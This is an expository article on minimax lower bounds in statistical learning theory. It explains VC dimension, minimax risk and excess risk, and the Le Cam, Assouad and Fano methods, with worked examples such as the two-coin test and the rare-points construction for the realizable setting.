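# Minimax lower bounds in statistical learning: why no learner can beat the VC-dimension rate, and how such bounds are proved

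## What a minimax lower bound says, and the terms it uses

In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction rules fitted to data, a minimax lower bound is a theorem that gives an error level no learning method can stay below on all the data sources in a given family, for a given number of examples. The best-known bounds concern binary classification, which means assigning one of two labels to an object, as a spam filter does with email. In these bounds, the error level depends, up to a constant factor, only on the number n of labelled examples and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d, which measures the richness of the set of classifiers the method is compared with. Even if some classifier in that set gets every label right, for any method there is a data source on which its average error is at least a constant times d/n. If the labels may be noisy, for any method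 there is a source on which its error exceeds that of the best classifier in the set by at least a constant times √(d/n). More computing time can't overcome these limits, because they come from a lack of information.

### Learners, risk and excess risk

A data distribution P is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an object and y is its label, 0 or 1. The label need not follow from the object. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the example of two papayas of the same colour and softness that taste different. A sample S consists of n examples, each with distribution P and independent of the others. A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to every object, and its risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example from P:

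L(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y ).

A learner is any rule A that turns a sample S of n labelled examples into a classifier A(S). It may use randomness and unlimited computation, but it does not know the distribution P. The definition is broad because a lower bound applies only to methods that fit it, and a method outside a narrower definition might do better. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues point out in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that their bound holds even for algorithms with infinite computational resources.

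Low risk is sometimes out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every classifier has risk 1/2. The theory therefore compares the learner with a fixed set H of classifiers, the hypothesis class. Write L* for the best risk in the class, the lowest risk that any hypothesis in H attains on P. The learner's excess risk is L(A(S)) − L*. A learner with risk 0.23, on a distribution where the best hypothesis has risk 0.20, has excess risk 0.03. (Notation varies between authors: Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, write L for the best risk in the class and keep L* for the best risk of any classifier whatever.)

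The obvious learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the sample. ERM is a proper learner, meaning its output always lies in H. An improper learner may output any classifier, and on some distributions it can have negative excess risk, since the best classifier overall may lie outside H.

The realizable setting allows only distributions with L* = 0, so some hypothesis fits the labels perfectly and excess risk equals risk. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly weaker condition, that H contain hypotheses of arbitrarily small risk. The agnostic setting allows every distribution, including all the realizable ones, so its worst case is at least as bad.

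### Shattering and VC dimension

A hypothesis class H shatters a set of m points if its hypotheses can label those points in all 2^m possible ways. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

Suppose H shatters a set and the sample contains half of its points. Whatever labels those points have, H contains a hypothesis that fits them and any given labelling of the other half. Knowing that H contains a perfect hypothesis therefore does not help a learner predict the labels of the unseen points.

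To prove that a class H has dimension d, one must find one set of d points that H shatters and show that H shatters no set of d + 1 points. For example, half-planes have dimension at least 3 because they shatter the corners of a triangle, even though they cannot shatter three points on a common line, where no half-plane contains the outer two points without the middle one.

Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1. The threshold classifier with cut-off a gives label 1 to every number below a and label 0 to the rest. The class shatters any single point c, because a cut-off above c gives it label 1 and a cut-off below c gives it label 0. The class cannot shatter any two points c₁ < c₂, because no threshold gives c₁ label 0 and c₂ label 1. A cut-off that gives c₁ label 0 is at or below c₁, so it is also below c₂ and gives c₂ label 0. Krishnamurthy (2017) notes in *Lecture 4* that the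 dimension rises to 2 if the class also includes thresholds with the two labels swapped.

Intervals, which give label 1 inside and label 0 outside, have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. Given three points c₁ < c₂ < c₃, the labels 1, 0, 1 are impossible, because an interval that contains c₁ and c₃ also contains c₂.

Half-spaces in k-dimensional space have VC dimension k + 1. A half-space classifier labels a point x by the sign of w·x + b, for some vector w and number b. It can give the origin and the k unit vectors any combination of the labels +1 and −1. If b is half the origin's label and the i-th coordinate of w is the i-th unit vector's label, then w·x + b has the correct sign at the origin, and also at each unit vector, where b is too small to change the sign. No set of k + 2 points can be labelled in every possible way. A short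 argument from linear dependence shows that any such set contains two disjoint groups with a weighted average in common. A half-space that contained all of the first group and none of the second would have to both contain and exclude that average.

In these examples the VC dimension roughly follows the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. The classifiers that output 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere have only one parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite. A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂ of its size, because shattering d points requires 2^d different hypotheses.

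### The minimax risk and the order of its quantifiers

The minimax risk of H at sample size n is

Mₙ(H) = inf_A sup_P E[ L(A(S)) − L* ].

The expectation E averages over the random sample and any random choices the learner makes. The supremum over all distributions the setting allows gives the learner's worst case, and the infimum is taken over all learners. Mₙ(H) is therefore the smallest worst-case expected excess risk that any learner can guarantee from n examples.

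A lower bound Mₙ(H) ≥ b means that for every n and every learner A, there is an admissible distribution P on which A has expected excess risk at least b, or arbitrarily close to b if no single distribution attains the supremum. Because the learner is fixed first, P may depend on A, n and H, but not on the sample A receives or on A's random choices.

This order matters even in the smallest possible case. Let H contain two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and let n be 0, so the learner has no data. It must output "always 1" with some probability q. Its expected risk is 1 − q under a distribution where every label is 1, and q under a distribution where every label is 0. The larger of these is at least 1/2, with equality when q = 1/2, so the minimax risk is 1/2. If we instead fix P before choosing the learner, the risk is 0 for each of the two distributions, because we can choose the learner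 that always outputs the right constant. For any class and any sample size, we can likewise choose a learner that suits P and ignores the data, so sup_P inf_A is never positive and doesn't measure how hard learning is.

The sample size n is also fixed before the distribution is chosen, so the bad distribution "may be different for each n", as Antos and Lugosi (1998) stress in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of Memorize, a learner that stores its examples and predicts the majority label it has seen for an object, or a default label for a new one. On a countably infinite set of objects, Memorize approaches the lowest possible risk on every fixed distribution as n grows. But a minimax lower bound concerns a fixed n, and for every n there is a distribution on which Memorize is likely to do badly, because most of the probability lies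 on objects it has not seen.

### Expected error and sample complexity

The minimax risk involves an average over samples. Much of the literature on learning instead fixes an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The sample complexity of H is the smallest n for which some learner has excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every admissible distribution. A lower bound of m on the sample complexity means that, for every learner given fewer than m examples, there is an admissible distribution on which its excess risk exceeds ε with probability greater than δ.

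In the realizable setting, a bound of the second form easily gives one of the first, because risk is never negative. If the risk exceeds ε with probability at least δ, its expectation is at least εδ. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100 a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. Setting δ = 1/100 and solving for ε in terms of n gives an expected risk of at least (d − 1)/(3200n) on some distribution, provided n is at least (d − 1)/4. This bound has the right order, d/n, but a much smaller constant than the direct bound that Antos and Lugosi quote for n ≥ d − 1, which is (d − 1)/(2en) · (1 − 1/n), where e ≈ 2.718.

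Converting a bound on expected risk into one on the probability of failure loses more. Risk never exceeds 1, so the probability that it exceeds ε is at least its expectation minus ε. When the expectation is of order d/n, this guarantees only a failure probability of order d/n, which shrinks as n grows. A sample-complexity bound needs a failure probability that stays above δ. Devroye and Lugosi try this conversion in the agnostic setting and call the resulting estimate of the sample size suboptimal. A bound in the ε, δ form therefore usually needs its own argument. It also contains a log(1/δ) term, which does not appear in an average over samples because it measures how many examples it takes to make an unlucky sample rare.

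### The rates

Each quantity in the table lies between two constant multiples of its entry, and the constants do not depend on n, d, ε, δ or the class. The entries hold for d ≥ 2, n at least of order d, and small ε and δ.

| Setting | Minimax risk from n examples | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable (L* = 0) | d/n | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic (any L*) | √(d/n) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

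The condition d ≥ 2 excludes degenerate cases, such as the class of two constant classifiers. That class has dimension 1, and in the realizable setting a single example is enough to identify the correct classifier. Apart from such cases, the lower bounds hold for every class of dimension d, because the proofs use only a set that H shatters. Learners that attain the rates exist in both settings.

Half-spaces in 100 dimensions, for which d = 101, illustrate the gap between the rows. With 1,000 examples, any learner has an expected risk of at least 1.8 per cent on some distribution, by the direct realizable bound. A good learner can guarantee an expected risk of at most 10.1 per cent, by the upper bound d/n that Antos and Lugosi credit to Haussler and co-authors. For the agnostic setting, Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC)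 Machine Learning Model*, find that the best general lower bound approaches 0.17·√(d/n) as n/d grows, or about 5.4 per cent here. To guarantee an expected excess risk of 1 per cent, a learner needs at least about 1,800 examples in the realizable setting and about 29,000 in the agnostic one.

The two rows are the ends of a scale. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, treat every value of L* separately and show that the optimal excess risk, with failure probability δ, is of order

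√( L*(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, and when L* is bounded away from zero, the first dominates. Ignoring δ, the two terms are equal when L* = d/n, which means the best hypothesis in H makes about d errors on n examples. When L* is smaller than this, the agnostic problem is no harder than the realizable one, up to constants.

### Where the bounds came from

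Devroye and Lugosi trace the lower bounds on expected error, in both settings, to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, and they credit Hans Simon with a 1993 proof of the agnostic bound. The ε, δ form comes from computer science. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which classes a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps. His model was later named PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They proved that, apart from technical conditions, a class is learnable in Valiant's sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, if computing time is ignored. Their lower bound on the sample size had one term that grew with d and another that grew with 1/ε. In the same year, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues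 replaced it with a bound that grows with d/ε.

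## Reducing learning to telling distributions apart

A minimax lower bound covers every possible learner, so a proof can't examine learners one at a time. The standard proof reduces learning to the simpler problem of identifying which distribution produced the data. Suppose the data come from one of a few known distributions, each with a different best classifier. If a learner had low risk on all of them, its output would reveal which one produced the sample. So if the distributions are too similar for n examples to tell them apart, no such learner exists.

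The proof has five steps.

1. Choose finitely many admissible distributions P₁, …, P_N. A learner's worst case over all admissible distributions is at least its worst case over these N.
2. Choose a prior, which is a probability for each member of the family (usually 1/N), and replace the learner's worst expected excess risk by its average under the prior.
3. Show that a classifier with low excess risk on one member has high excess risk on every other member. A learner with low average excess risk would then usually identify the member that produced the sample.
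4. Bound how often any procedure can identify the member from n examples, using a measure of distance between distributions.
5. Tune the family so that its members are far apart in loss, which makes a wrong identification costly, and close in distribution, which makes identification hard.

The two aims in step 5 conflict, and most of the skill in a lower-bound proof lies in balancing them.

### Replacing the worst case by an average

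Write r(h, P) for the excess risk of a classifier h on the distribution P. Let aᵢ be a learner's expected excess risk on Pᵢ, and let wᵢ be the prior probability of Pᵢ. No aᵢ exceeds the largest one, and the weights add up to 1, so

w₁a₁ + … + w_N a_N ≤ (w₁ + … + w_N) · max aᵢ = max aᵢ.

If the average on the left is at least b for every learner, then each learner has expected excess risk at least b on some member of the family, so Mₙ(H) ≥ b. The argument does not identify that member, which may differ between learners.

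The average is easier to handle than the maximum. Under a prior, the index J of the true distribution is a random variable, so J and the sample S have a single joint distribution. The learner's best strategy is then to choose, for each sample, the classifier with the lowest average excess risk given that sample.

How much this step loses depends on the prior. A prior that puts all its weight on one member gives the useless bound 0, but a good prior may lose nothing. Kandasamy's *Lower Bounds* gives the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ² from n draws, under squared error. The sample mean has expected error σ²/n whatever the true mean is. If the prior on the true mean is normal with variance τ², the lowest possible average error is 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²), which approaches σ²/n as τ grows. The sample mean is therefore exactly minimax optimal.

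Because of the averaging step, a lower bound on the average excess risk of deterministic learners also holds for randomised learners. A randomised learner draws random bits and then applies a deterministic rule that depends on them. Its average excess risk under the prior is the mean, over the bits, of those rules' average excess risks, so it is at least the average excess risk of the best deterministic rule.

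Randomising can, however, lower the worst-case risk. In the earlier example of two constant classifiers and no data, the minimax risk is 1/2, but every deterministic learner has worst-case risk 1. Under the uniform prior, both deterministic and randomised learners have average risk 1/2. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) explains why randomising does not help on average in terms of information, since random bits that are independent of the target carry no information about it.

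### From a learner to a test

A test ψ is any rule that takes a sample and names a member of the family. Call the family λ-separated if no classifier has excess risk below λ on two different members. Any learner A gives a test, which runs A on the sample and names the member on which the resulting classifier has the lowest excess risk. Suppose the true member is P_J and the classifier has excess risk below λ on it. By separation, its excess risk on every other member is at least λ, so the test names P_J correctly. Whenever the test is wrong, then, the learner's excess risk is at least λ. If excess risk is never negative on the family, it follows that

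Mₙ(H) ≥ λ · min over ψ of P( ψ(S) ≠ J ),

where J has the prior distribution. The learner need not try to identify anything, since the test exists only for the proof.

Even an improper learner cannot have negative excess risk on the usual hard families, because their distributions are supported on a set that H shatters, so H contains a classifier with the lowest risk any classifier can achieve.

Many texts prove separation with the triangle inequality: if any two targets disagree with probability at least 2λ, no classifier can be within λ of both. This can understate the separation by a factor of two. Gentile and Helmbold give the example of two objects with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, where ε ≤ 1/2, and two targets that disagree only on the rarer object. The targets are ε apart, so the triangle inequality gives a separation of only ε/2. But every classifier is wrong about the rarer object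 for one of the targets, so the pair is ε-separated.

The number of distributions in the family also matters. Kandasamy explains that a large family tends to have small separation, while a small family can have large separation but its members are easy to tell apart.

### Total variation, Hellinger distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence

With two members P and Q, the least possible error of a test has an exact formula. Suppose a test names Q when the sample falls in some set E, and P otherwise. Its two error probabilities add up to P(E) + 1 − Q(E), which is 1 minus the difference Q(E) − P(E). The largest value of this difference over all sets E is the total variation distance TV(P, Q). The smallest total error is therefore 1 − TV(P, Q), and under equal prior probabilities

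P( ψ(S) ≠ J ) ≥ ½ (1 − TV(P, Q)).

The best test, known as the Neyman–Pearson test, names the distribution under which the observed sample is more likely.

Here P and Q must be the distributions of the whole sample of n examples, and their total variation distance is often hard to compute. Proofs therefore use two other measures. Suppose for simplicity that the data take discrete values z, with probabilities p(z) and q(z). Then

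TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|,

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√p(z) − √q(z))²,

KL(P, Q) = Σ p(z) log( p(z)/q(z) ).

H is the Hellinger distance (unrelated to the hypothesis class H), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p(z)/q(z)), when the data come from P. It is not symmetric in P and Q, and it is infinite if some value is possible under P but impossible under Q.

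Write Pⁿ for the distribution of n independent draws from P. The probability of a sample is a product over its draws. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so KL adds up:

KL(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = n · KL(P, Q).

For the Hellinger distance, the quantity 1 − H², called the affinity, multiplies:

1 − H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = (1 − H²(P, Q))ⁿ, and hence H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ n · H²(P, Q).

Total variation has no such formula. The total variation between samples of n examples is at most n · TV(P, Q), but this bound is usually far too large to be useful. A typical proof computes KL or H² for one example, scales it up to n examples, and converts to total variation only at the end. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, give the conversion TV ≤ √2 · H. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, lists two conversions for KL, Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber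 inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). Pinsker's is sharper when KL is small, but once KL reaches 2 its bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite KL.

The Hellinger distance is needed when KL is infinite. Balakrishnan and Tong compare the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and on [c, 1 + c]. Each puts some probability where the other puts none, so KL is infinite, but H² is c. The two are hard to tell apart when c is a small multiple of 1/n, which gives a lower bound of order 1/n² on the squared error in locating such an interval. KL is also infinite between two distributions that give one object opposite noise-free labels, because a single example of that object is enough to tell which distribution is the true one.

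### Two coins

A coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, each case being equally likely in advance. How often must a test based on n flips be wrong? For one flip,

KL = (½ + γ) log( (½ + γ)/(½ − γ) ) + (½ − γ) log( (½ − γ)/(½ + γ) ) = 2γ log( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) ).

For small γ the last logarithm is about 4γ, so the divergence is about 8γ² per flip, and about 8γ²n for n flips. Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most about √(8γ²n/2) = 2γ√n. Any test therefore errs with probability at least about

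½ (1 − 2γ√n).

For γ = 0.05 and n = 25, this is ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The table compares the three measures for these values, computed without the approximation.

| Measure | One flip | 25 flips | Lower bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, multiplied by n | 0.100 | at most 2.5 | none |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.257 |
| KL divergence, with Pinsker | 0.020 | 0.502 | 0.250 |

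The best test is to choose the side that came up more often. Its error probability is 0.306, so both useful bounds are fairly close to the true value. They loosen as n grows. At n = 100 the bound from Pinsker's inequality falls to zero, although a majority vote over about 100 flips is still wrong roughly 16 per cent of the time.

The coins become a learning problem if heads and tails are the labels 1 and 0 of a single object. The better label is wrong with probability 1/2 − γ and the other with probability 1/2 + γ, so choosing the wrong one costs an excess risk of 2γ. Multiplying this cost by the error probability shows that every learner has expected excess risk of at least about

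2γ · ½ (1 − 2γ√n) = γ (1 − 2γ√n)

on one of the two distributions. Now γ is free to choose. If it is much smaller than 1/√n, a wrong choice costs little, and if it is much larger, the flips give the answer away. The expression is largest at γ = 1/(4√n), where it equals 1/(8√n). The bound has the agnostic rate's dependence on n, but it contains no d.

### Le Cam's two-point method

The coin argument is a case of a method due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Choose two distributions P₀ and P₁, with excess risk never negative on either, and a number λ such that r(h, P₀) + r(h, P₁) ≥ λ for every classifier h. Then

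Mₙ(H) ≥ (λ/2) · (1 − TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ)).

Here λ is the smallest combined loss that any classifier can have on the pair, and 1 − TV is the smallest total error of any test based on n examples.

For the proof, give each distribution prior probability 1/2. Suppose a sample s has probabilities p₀(s) and p₁(s) under the two distributions, and the learner answers it with the classifier h. The contribution of s to the average excess risk is

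½ ( p₀(s) r(h, P₀) + p₁(s) r(h, P₁) ),

which is at least (λ/2) times the smaller of p₀(s) and p₁(s). These smaller values add up, over all samples, to 1 − TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ).

Le Cam's method works well when the difficulty lies in a single yes-or-no question or a single unknown number. It gives too weak a bound when a learner can be wrong in many directions at once. In Kandasamy's example, the task is to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance σ² in each coordinate. The sample mean has expected squared error dσ²/n, but two candidate means differ in only one direction, so the two-point bound is of order σ²/n, which is too small by a factor of d. A lower bound in terms of VC dimension must include this kind of factor.

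### Assouad's method

Patrice Assouad's method recovers the factor d by running d two-point problems side by side. It uses a family with one distribution P_b for each string b of d zeros and ones. These strings are the corners of a d-dimensional hypercube, and two of them are neighbours if they differ in one position. Suppose the excess risk is at least a sum of d non-negative terms r₁, …, r_d, and that r_j(h, P_b) + r_j(h, P_b′) ≥ λ for every classifier h whenever b and b′ differ only in position j. Then

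Mₙ(H) ≥ (dλ/2) · (1 − T),

where T is the largest total variation distance between P_bⁿ and P_b′ⁿ over all pairs of neighbours.

The proof starts from a uniform prior over the 2^d strings. For each position j, the strings can be grouped into pairs that differ only at j. Le Cam's argument, with r_j as the loss, shows that the average of r_j over any such pair is at least (λ/2)(1 − T). Averaging over the pairs preserves this bound, and summing over the d positions multiplies it by d. Since the strings in a pair agree everywhere except at j, the bound on r_j holds even for a learner that knows every other position of b.

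Classification fits these conditions well because risk is a sum over objects. Let H shatter the points x₁, …, x_d, let P_b put all its probability on them, and let b_j be the better label at x_j. If c is the difference in error probability between the worse and the better label, then

r(h, P_b) = Σ_j P(x_j) · c · 1[ h(x_j) ≠ b_j ],

where the last factor is 1 if h gives x_j the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Since H shatters the points, some hypothesis in H has the better label everywhere. The formula therefore measures excess risk against the best risk in the class, and it can't be negative even for an improper learner. Whatever label h gives x_j, it is wrong for exactly one of any two neighbours that differ at j. If all the points have the same probability, λ is simply P(x_j) · c. Such neighbours also have the same distribution except for the label of x_j, so only examples of x_j help to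 tell them apart. The proofs of both rates use a hypercube of this kind, with rarely sampled points when labels are free of noise and slightly biased labels when they are noisy.

Assouad's method depends on the loss being a sum over coordinates. *Assouad's lemma*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, considers estimating a d-dimensional normal mean when the loss is the largest error in any coordinate, which is not such a sum. The method then gives a lower bound of order 1/√n, but the correct order is √(log d / n).

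### Fano's inequality

The third way to finish comes from information theory and bears the name of Robert Fano. Let J be uniform on N members, so that someone who has not seen the sample has uncertainty log N about J. The mutual information I(J; S) is the average amount by which the sample reduces this uncertainty. Every test satisfies

P( ψ(S) ≠ J ) ≥ 1 − ( I(J; S) + log 2 ) / log N.

The proof in Chen and Jiang (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds*, splits the uncertainty that remains after seeing the sample, log N − I(J; S), into two parts. Let q be the test's error probability. Whether the test is right is a yes-or-no question, with uncertainty at most log 2. If it is right, nothing more remains to be known about J, and if it is wrong, which happens with probability q, the uncertainty is still at most log N. Therefore

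log N − I(J; S) ≤ log 2 + q log N,

and solving for q gives the inequality.

The mutual information is at most the average KL divergence between pairs of members, and so at most nK, where K is the largest divergence between two members for one example. Combining this with a λ-separated family gives

Mₙ(H) ≥ λ · ( 1 − (nK + log 2)/log N ).

In the convenient form that Kandasamy states, the bound is λ/2 whenever N ≥ 16 and K ≤ log N/(4n).

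A full hypercube is a poor family for this inequality. Neighbouring corners are close in loss, which makes λ small, while opposite corners are far apart in distribution, which makes K large. In the example of the d-dimensional normal mean, the bound again lacks the factor d. The usual remedy is to use only some of the corners, chosen by the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory. For d ≥ 8, it guarantees a set of at least 2^(d/8) corners, any two of which differ in at least d/8 positions. Using only these corners raises the separation by a factor of order d while log N remains of order d, so the lower bound becomes dσ²/n up to a constant. Kandasamy's version needs d ≥ 32, and its constant is small. When losses add up over positions, Assouad's method gives the same rate with less work.

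Fano's inequality is the better choice when the loss does not split into a sum, or when the class contains far more than 2^d well-separated targets. Gentile and Helmbold study a class of the second kind, the unions of k intervals in the unit interval, for which d = 2k. Objects are uniformly distributed, and each label flips with a fixed probability. They cut the unit interval into k blocks and each block into about 1/(4ε) cells, and let a target consist of one cell from each block. There are about (1/(4ε))^k such targets, so a learner needs information of order d · log(1/ε) to identify the target to accuracy ε. At a constant noise rate, one example gives information of order at most ε, so the learner needs on the order of (d/ε) · log(1/ε) examples, even if it knows the distribution of the objects and the noise rate. A hypercube over a shattered set has only 2^d members, too few to produce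 the factor log(1/ε). Without noise, an example can give information of order up to ε · log(1/ε), so the logarithms cancel and the bound is d/ε.

### From expected error to the probability of failure

All three methods can give a lower bound on the expected excess risk. Converting this into a lower bound on the probability of failure weakens the result greatly if we only know that the excess risk is at most 1, but on a hard family the excess risk has a much smaller maximum.

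Suppose a random loss Z lies between 0 and B and has expectation at least μ. For any t < μ, the loss is at most t when it does not exceed t, and at most B when it does. So μ ≤ t + (B − t) · P(Z > t), and therefore

P(Z > t) ≥ (μ − t)/(B − t).

This is the reverse Markov inequality. In Assouad's setting for classification, let Z be the loss from wrong labels on the d points, which is at most B = dλ. If T ≤ 1/2, the expectation of Z is at least dλ/4 on some member of the family. Taking t = dλ/8, the probability that Z exceeds t is then at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7. So for any n, if we tune the family to that n, every learner has excess risk above dλ/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some distribution in the family. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, prove a general result of this type that converts a bound on minimax risk over a bounded part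 of the problem into a bound on the error at a given failure probability.

This step gives a fixed failure probability and no log(1/δ) term. That term comes from applying the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to two distributions. Ma and colleagues show that if KL(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ) is less than log( 1/(4δ(1 − δ)) ), every test has an error probability above δ on at least one of them. For coins with γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this means no test with 160 flips or fewer can keep both error probabilities at or below 0.01. A majority vote needs about 540 flips, so the bound is too low by a factor of between three and four, but it correctly grows with log(1/δ). A lower bound on the sample complexity proportional to d + log(1/δ) usually combines a separate proof for each term. This works because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

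### Learners that choose their own data

So far, the learner has received its examples passively. In a bandit problem, it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown random rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The distribution of the data then depends on the learner's choices, which makes the mutual information in Fano's inequality hard to bound. The separation condition is also too strict for many such problems, because it must hold for every possible decision.

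*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) replaces the three methods with a single theorem that covers both kinds of learner. The proof compares the real interaction with "ghost data", an outcome drawn from a reference distribution Q independently of the true model. Let ρ be the probability that the ghost outcome has loss below λ on a model drawn at random from the prior, which is the success rate of a learner whose data are unrelated to the true model. If the average divergence of the real data from Q is smaller than the divergence between a coin with bias 1 − δ and a coin with bias ρ, the data cannot raise the success rate from ρ to more than 1 − δ, so the learner's loss is at least λ with probability at least δ. The divergence may be total variation, Hellinger, KL or any other f-divergence. The theorem does not need the strict separation condition,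 because only the average ρ matters.

Fano's inequality comes from using KL divergence with N separated models, where ρ is at most 1/N. Le Cam's method comes from using total variation with two models, where ρ is at most 1/2. Applying Le Cam's method to one position at a time gives Assouad's method.

The theorem improves on earlier results for interactive problems. Earlier general lower bounds for these problems, based on the decision-estimation coefficient, extended Le Cam's method and had the same weakness in high dimension. For linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of a d-dimensional choice, they gave d/ε² rounds, while the correct order is d²/ε². Chen and colleagues add a second quantity, the fractional covering number, which measures how hard it is to find a near-optimal decision. Adding it closes the gap between upper and lower bounds, up to polynomial factors,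 when the set of possible models is convex. The fractional covering number also determines which bandit problems a learner can solve in finitely many rounds, although the upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds may still differ exponentially. The theorem does not change the rates for passive classification, and its version of Le Cam's inequality has λ/4 where the direct proof gives λ/2.

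## Proving the bound when labels are free of noise

In the realizable setting, a single example of a point determines its label, so a learner that remembers the labels it has seen can err only on points missing from the sample. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that the difficulty of a hard family must therefore come from a large collection of points the learner has not seen. The remaining choice is how much probability to give those points.

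### Equal mass on every shattered point

The simplest choice is to treat all the points alike. Let H shatter x₁, …, x_d, give each of these points probability 1/d, and choose each point's label by flipping a fair coin. Because H shatters the points, for every outcome of the coin flips it contains a hypothesis that fits the labels, so the distribution is always realizable.

A learner given n ≤ d/2 examples sees at most half of the points, so a new example falls on an unseen point with probability at least 1/2. The sample contains no information about that point's label, so the learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2. The expected risk averaged over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so some labelling has expected risk of at least 1/4. Vaughan (2011), in *VC Dimension Lower Bound*, concludes that on this labelling the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/8. If d is infinite,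 H shatters a set of 2n points for every n, so no sample size is enough.

This argument gives the right dependence on d but not on ε. Blumer and colleagues use the same distribution for any accuracy, noting that the average risk is at least (d − n)/(2d), and find that a learner needs at least

d · (1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ))

examples. For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, where d = 101, and ε = δ = 0.01, this is 97. Asking for more accuracy hardly changes the answer, since the expression never exceeds d.

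This distribution is too easy for a cleverer calculation to improve the bound much. A given point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/d)ⁿ, which is about e^(−n/d). A learner that memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest by coin flips therefore has expected risk ½(1 − 1/d)ⁿ, whatever the labelling. This falls to ε after about d · log(1/(2ε)) examples. With d = 101, the learner's expected risk is below 1 per cent after 394 examples, although every learner needs about 1,800 on some other distributions. A bound of order d/ε requires a distribution whose hard points are so rare that a sample much larger than d still misses many of them.

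### The rare-points family

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues put nearly all the probability on one point and spread the remaining 8ε over the other d − 1 points. Mistakes on these rare points can still produce an error above ε, but only a fraction 8ε of the examples, on average, fall on them, so seeing half of them takes on the order of d/ε examples.

For d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, this family gives their lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) on the sample complexity. (In their proof the letter d stands for the VC dimension minus one.)

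Let H shatter x₀, x₁, …, x_{d−1}. Set P(x₀) = 1 − 8ε and give each of the other points, which we call rare, probability P(xᵢ) = 8ε/(d − 1). This is possible because ε ≤ 1/8. Fix the label of x₀ and flip a fair coin for the label of each rare point. This gives a family of 2^(d−1) possible targets, and for each one, H contains a hypothesis that fits it.

We may assume the learner always labels x₀ correctly, because correcting its output there can only lower its risk. If it mislabels W of the rare points, its risk is W · 8ε/(d − 1), which is at most 8ε.

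**Average risk on a thin sample.** Call a sample thin if it contains at most half of the rare points, that is, at most (d − 1)/2 different ones. Whether a sample is thin depends on the points in it and not on their labels. Fix the points of a thin sample, the labels of those points and the learner's random bits. The learner's classifier is now fixed too, but the labels of the unseen points are still fair coin flips, so each unseen rare point has the wrong label with probability 1/2. There are at least (d − 1)/2 such points, so W is at least (d − 1)/4 on average, and the average risk is at least

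(8ε/(d − 1)) · (d − 1)/4 = 2ε.

**One bad labelling.** The inequality holds for every thin sample and every choice of random bits, so it also holds on average over both. At least one labelling therefore has expected risk of at least 2ε, given that the sample is thin.

For that labelling, the risk averages at least 2ε, and the heavy point keeps it from exceeding 8ε. By the reverse Markov inequality, these two bounds imply that the risk exceeds ε with probability at least (2ε − ε)/(8ε − ε) = 1/7.

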